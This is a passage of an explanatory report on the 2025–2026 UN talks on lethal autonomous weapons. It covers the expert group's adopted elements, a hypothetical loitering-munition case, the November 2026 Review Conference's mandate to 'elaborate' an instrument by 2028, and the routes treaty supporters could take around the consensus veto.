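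The American delegate described his government's concern as technical. He said the drafters had to state accurately anything they presented as a legal principle, and make clear where they went beyond the law. States also have different duties because they have joined different treaties. Turkey, for instance, is not party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty containing much of the modern law on targeting, and did not want the word "must" to bind it to that treaty's rules. In den Bosch acknowledged a related complaint that some terms, probably those about reliability and predictability, had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law.

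These are good reasons to reword legal statements but weaker reasons to delete recommendations, which make no claim about what the law requires. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains clauses similar to those deleted, according to Yu, although President Trump ordered a revision of it in June 2026. The United States therefore probably objected more to accepting the safeguards internationally than to the safeguards themselves. After adoption, its delegate said the group had simply needed more time on some issues, including when states should review modified weapons.

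India's delegate warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security realities. Israel did not want anyone to treat the report as deciding in advance what form any instrument would take.

### An illustration: a munition that hunts vehicles

In a hypothetical case, an army launches a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds a target. For forty minutes, its image-recognition software searches a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for armoured vehicles. The aircraft dives on the first match without anyone confirming the strike.

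The munition meets the adopted definition because the crew chose a class of targets and the software picks the vehicle. Adding a remote-control mode would not change this, since the definition is based on what the weapon can do. The munition does not meet the definition if the crew has spotted a column of six tanks and sends it after that column, which is a "specific group of targets". The definition does not settle whether this still holds if the munition loses the column and finds similar tanks two kilometres away, or if the crew's picture of the column is an hour old.

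The munition is not banned outright, because an army could use it lawfully over an empty desert, but its use over farmland is harder to judge. If the software mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for an armoured vehicle, and a hundred lorries cross the area in forty minutes, it will misidentify one on average. Under the December text, the commander could not launch unless the effects could be anticipated and limited. Without that clause, the commander would be bound only by the general rules against indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. Neither version sets an acceptable error rate.

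With the same traffic, a ten-minute patrol would cut the average number of false matches from 1 to 0.25. The December text advised limits of this kind but gave no figures, so an army could claim to comply whether its patrols lasted ten minutes or four hours. If the ICRC is right that the adopted text lacks operational guidance, that text helps the commander even less.

The crew chose the area, the time and the target profile, but the adopted wording does not settle whether this amounts to "control and human judgment". Those choices would probably satisfy Turkey, which does not think a person must directly control every phase. Russia would leave the matter to the army's own government, and campaigners for meaningful human control would want more.

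Lawyers have to review the munition before the army fields it, but only as far as the state's existing obligations require. The December text advised a new review after changes such as retraining the software to recognise pickup trucks, which both insurgents and farmers drive. The adopted text omits that advice, so a state that reads its existing duties narrowly could skip the new review.

If the munition then destroys a farmer's truck, the army cannot blame the software. Investigators would still need to know what the camera captured and why the software found a match. A traceability requirement would have helped them. Without one, they may be unable to tell whether a commander or an engineer made the error.

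### How close the text came to the appeal

The elements the group produced are not binding, although Guterres had asked for a binding instrument. ThePrint reported that In den Bosch had said in March that the 2026 deadline would realistically be missed. The substance of the adopted text is fairly close to the most natural reading of Guterres's 2023 recommendation, which is to ban weapons that lack human control and cannot be used lawfully, and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

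The draft is much further from what Guterres and Spoljaric asked for together. It omits the ban on unpredictable weapons and the moral line against machines targeting people, and its limits on time, place and targets are vague at best. The ICRC welcomed the agreement that control and human judgement must remain in the use of force. Its delegate called the lack of operational guidance "a missed opportunity, but it is far from a dead end".

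Supporters had wanted to move to negotiations before the text was finished. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* lists 39 CCW parties and three observers. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of CCW parties (70).

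The 42 had endorsed a fuller text than the one the group adopted, but Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Norway and the ICRC called the shortened version a sufficient basis for negotiations. The ICRC and Norway argued that negotiators could resolve the outstanding issues later. The text does not prevent this, but negotiators working under the CCW would again need the consent of the governments that had just insisted on the cuts.

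## The November 2026 conference and its decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, and nearly 100 states had asked for negotiations on a binding treaty. Instead, the parties instructed the group to spend two more years writing "an instrument" and then recommend whether it should be binding.

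### The proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the quickest route to a treaty. Under their plan, an expert group would negotiate for twenty-five days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). In a working paper of 13 November, the seven argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations rather than repeat the same discussion, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which is based on the conference documents.

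Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, drafted a slower version and released it as the designated chair of one of the conference's main committees, not as a Peruvian national proposal. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the plan provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. A clear majority backed it early in the conference week, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

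The United States asked for five more years and a non-binding text. Russia had also made clear that it preferred discussions over negotiations, and voluntary guidelines over a protocol.

| Proposal | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
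| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

Britain, France and Germany stood somewhere in between, but accounts of their positions differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites Politico's report that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were resisting binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian listed Britain, France and Germany among the advocates of a non-binding agreement. Most likely all three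 were willing to start writing rules but would not promise in advance to be bound by them.

China was more open to a treaty than the United States or Russia, at least in principle. The Guardian listed it among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. But China had abstained on 29 October, when 163 states in the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", and it has long favoured a narrow ban. Its 2018 paper for the expert group described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. That description would apparently exclude any weapon that can be switched off after it starts.

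India's opposition has softened in the Assembly, where it voted no in 2023 but was not among the five states that voted no in October. Lex International still counts India among the main opponents of negotiations in the Geneva talks.

### The argument over a treaty

The United States made the most developed case against new law in its working paper of 4 November, whose reasoning Edwards (2026) sets out in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It argued that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that nobody has established that they are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. It also argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules sooner than a treaty, update them as technology changed, and avoid creating a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified. Finally, it argued that "appropriate use of autonomous functions" can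 reduce the risk to civilians, so hampering responsible innovation would defeat the convention's own purpose.

The claim about indiscriminate weapons is correct for the category as a whole, since a ship's missile defence is not indiscriminate. But neither the seven states nor Schialer proposed a blanket ban, and the ICRC wants to prohibit only unpredictable weapons and those that target people. The claim about civilian safety relies on the broad term "autonomous functions", which includes guidance that steers a bomb onto a target a person has chosen. Such guidance may well spare civilians, but that is poor evidence that software should choose the target.

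The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with the American timetable. The first version of the non-binding text would have been ready at the end of 2029, about two years after the seven states' draft treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate one within fifteen months. The American argument about updates is stronger, because guidelines would be easier to change than a treaty. The CCW already allows separate legal regimes, since each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

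Opponents also rely on each state's own legal reviews of new weapons. Reviews can catch a defective system, but governments that read the law differently can reach different results on the same munition. Supporters of a treaty want common answers to such questions and an end to what Human Rights Watch calls gaps in accountability when an attack goes wrong. A binding treaty would achieve this only if negotiators included rules on records and responsibility, like those that delegates cut from the expert group's text in September. A treaty would still give other governments an agreed obligation to cite when a state broke the rules.

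The hardest objection to answer concerns countries with dangerous neighbours. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than binding provisions, and that all the states with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 warns that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan and leave the weapons around it unregulated. Non-binding rules would not restrain those neighbours either, but Japan would give nothing up. This is a reason to be careful about what a treaty prohibits. The objection is much weaker against a ban on unpredictable weapons, which an army has its own reasons to avoid, than against a ban on weapons that target soldiers.

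### A week without an agenda

Guterres addressed the opening day by video. According to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026), he urged delegates from more than 120 states to "seize this moment" and move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", the wording he and Spoljaric had used in August. He also asked them to prevent the use and spread of "these merciless weapons". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called the previous Friday for a treaty that would ban weapons that target people.

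By then the conference was already in procedural trouble. The EU is not a party to the CCW, but the parties have long let observer organisations speak. Løvold (2026) had reported on the Sunday, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, that diplomats expected Russia to object. Russia did object, and because the parties also settle procedure by consensus, they could not adopt an agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes the dispute over observers' rights that disrupted the opening day.

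The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, kept the talks going in informal meetings, which did not need an adopted agenda. This avoided the Russian objection but shut out observers, including the EU, and the important drafting took place in private. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of countries that have not joined the convention. The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure. They also dropped the introductory part of the final declaration and could not carry out the purpose of a Review Conference, a formal review of how the convention was working.

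Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that many delegations increasingly regard the EU as disruptive and hypocritical, because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and says relatively little about Gaza. That may explain why the EU was a convenient target for Russia's complaint, but not why Russia also resisted the substance of the mandate all week.

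### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the final two days. Løvold writes for a blog published by Lex International and clearly wants a treaty, but the account is detailed, and Rauf confirms the outcome.

By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of Schialer's draft in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the old mandate's verbs, and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.

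During the night, treaty supporters gradually gave up the promise of a protocol. They first accepted an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but carry "the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption too, which brought them close to France's hybrid. Around 2 a.m. the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Delegations reached a deal about an hour later.

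A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. The fear was reasonable, because the expert group's mandate was ending and without a new one the parties would have had no agreed talks on autonomous weapons. The majority therefore had more to lose from failure than Russia did, so it compromised.

### The mandate

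Reports published that weekend differed on what the parties had agreed. On Friday evening, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, and Politico reported that the decision did not mention a binding instrument. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the final document does not rule out any legal form and expressly raises the possibility of a binding protocol.

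The expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. The group will start from the elements it adopted in September, which the conference endorsed. These include general limits on target types, duration and area.

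The expert group will also recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. In 2027 the group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will brief the parties' annual meeting of 10 to 12 November. Its report is due at the 2028 annual meeting.

The new mandate goes modestly further than the previous one, which allowed the group to draft only the "elements" of an instrument from 2024 to 2026. The group can now write the instrument itself, which could still become a binding protocol even though the mandate doesn't use that word. In 2002 the parties told an earlier expert group to negotiate an instrument on explosives left behind after fighting, without specifying that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted it as a protocol. But in 2002, unlike now, the major military powers were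 willing to negotiate. The group must adopt its report by consensus, and the 2028 meeting will in practice decide by consensus too, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol at either stage.

### How the participants judged it

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". But she conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but saw a strong signal in the number of states that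 wanted one.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots called any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, or that did not specify an outcome, a "meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". States accepted such a mandate, and the group complained that it was "watered-down".

Nakamitsu and the Swiss were comparing the result with the real possibility of no agreement, while the campaigners were comparing it with what most governments had asked for. The conference failed to deliver what those governments wanted, but supporters of a treaty did better than they would have with no agreement. The deadline is Schialer's 2028 rather than the American 2031, and the group may still recommend a treaty. However, the Americans got their ten days of meetings a year, and every opponent of a treaty kept the power to block one.

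### Routes around the veto

Treaty supporters can try to use Article 8 of the convention, which allows any party to propose a new protocol in writing. As Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains, the Secretary-General, as depositary, then asks all the parties for their views and must convene a conference if a majority agrees, which means 65 of the 128 parties. States outside the convention can also take part, which would address Egypt's complaint.

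The proposal appears to have enough votes, but with fewer to spare than campaigners' headline number suggests. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument midway through the Review Conference. Its longer-running tally is 130, and the 98 is probably lower because it includes only states that took that position at the conference itself. Only parties count towards the 65, and some of the states that want a treaty may not be parties. In September, Human Rights Watch put the number of parties favouring negotiations at 70. If six of those preferred not to defy Russia and the United States in writing, the proposal would fail.

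Adopting a protocol would be harder than convening the conference. Article 8 provides that the conference adopts new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia or the United States could attend and insist that any state could still veto a protocol. Supporters could answer that Article 8 does not mention consensus and that a conference can set its own rules, but the dispute might take up the conference's time, as the one over observers nearly did in November. If supporters won the dispute, the protocol would enter into force six months after twenty states had accepted it. Countries outside the CCW would have to join the convention first.

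A General Assembly mandate avoids this uncertainty, because a majority there can convene a negotiating conference and no state can block it. The Assembly did this for nuclear weapons in December 2016, and the conference adopted a ban treaty the following July. The difficulty is political, because the resolutions on autonomous weapons left the matter to the talks in Geneva, and states that voted yes in October were not voting to move them. The new mandate makes moving them harder, since hesitant governments can now say they are waiting for the 2028 report.

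Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN's forums, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. After the 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiating a cluster munitions ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin fifteen months later. Participants in such talks accept the goal at the outset, so opponents cannot dilute the text. This is the quickest route to a strong treaty, but also the one most likely to leave out the countries that matter militarily. China, India, Russia and the United States have joined neither convention. Countries that do join can also withdraw. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine convention.

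Autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than landmines or cluster munitions. Inspectors can recognise a mine, and a government can count the mines it destroys. A drone that needs a pilot's approval before each strike may look identical to one that does not, and a software change could remove the need for approval. Members of a stand-alone treaty would need some way to show each other what their weapons' software allows.

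Rauf expects the choice of route to depend on whether the 2027 and 2028 sessions produce anything and, if they don't, whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to change venue. Løvold thinks the majority has waited long enough. The seven states are due in Geneva on 1 March 2027, and they could still attend if they used Article 8 or started a separate process.
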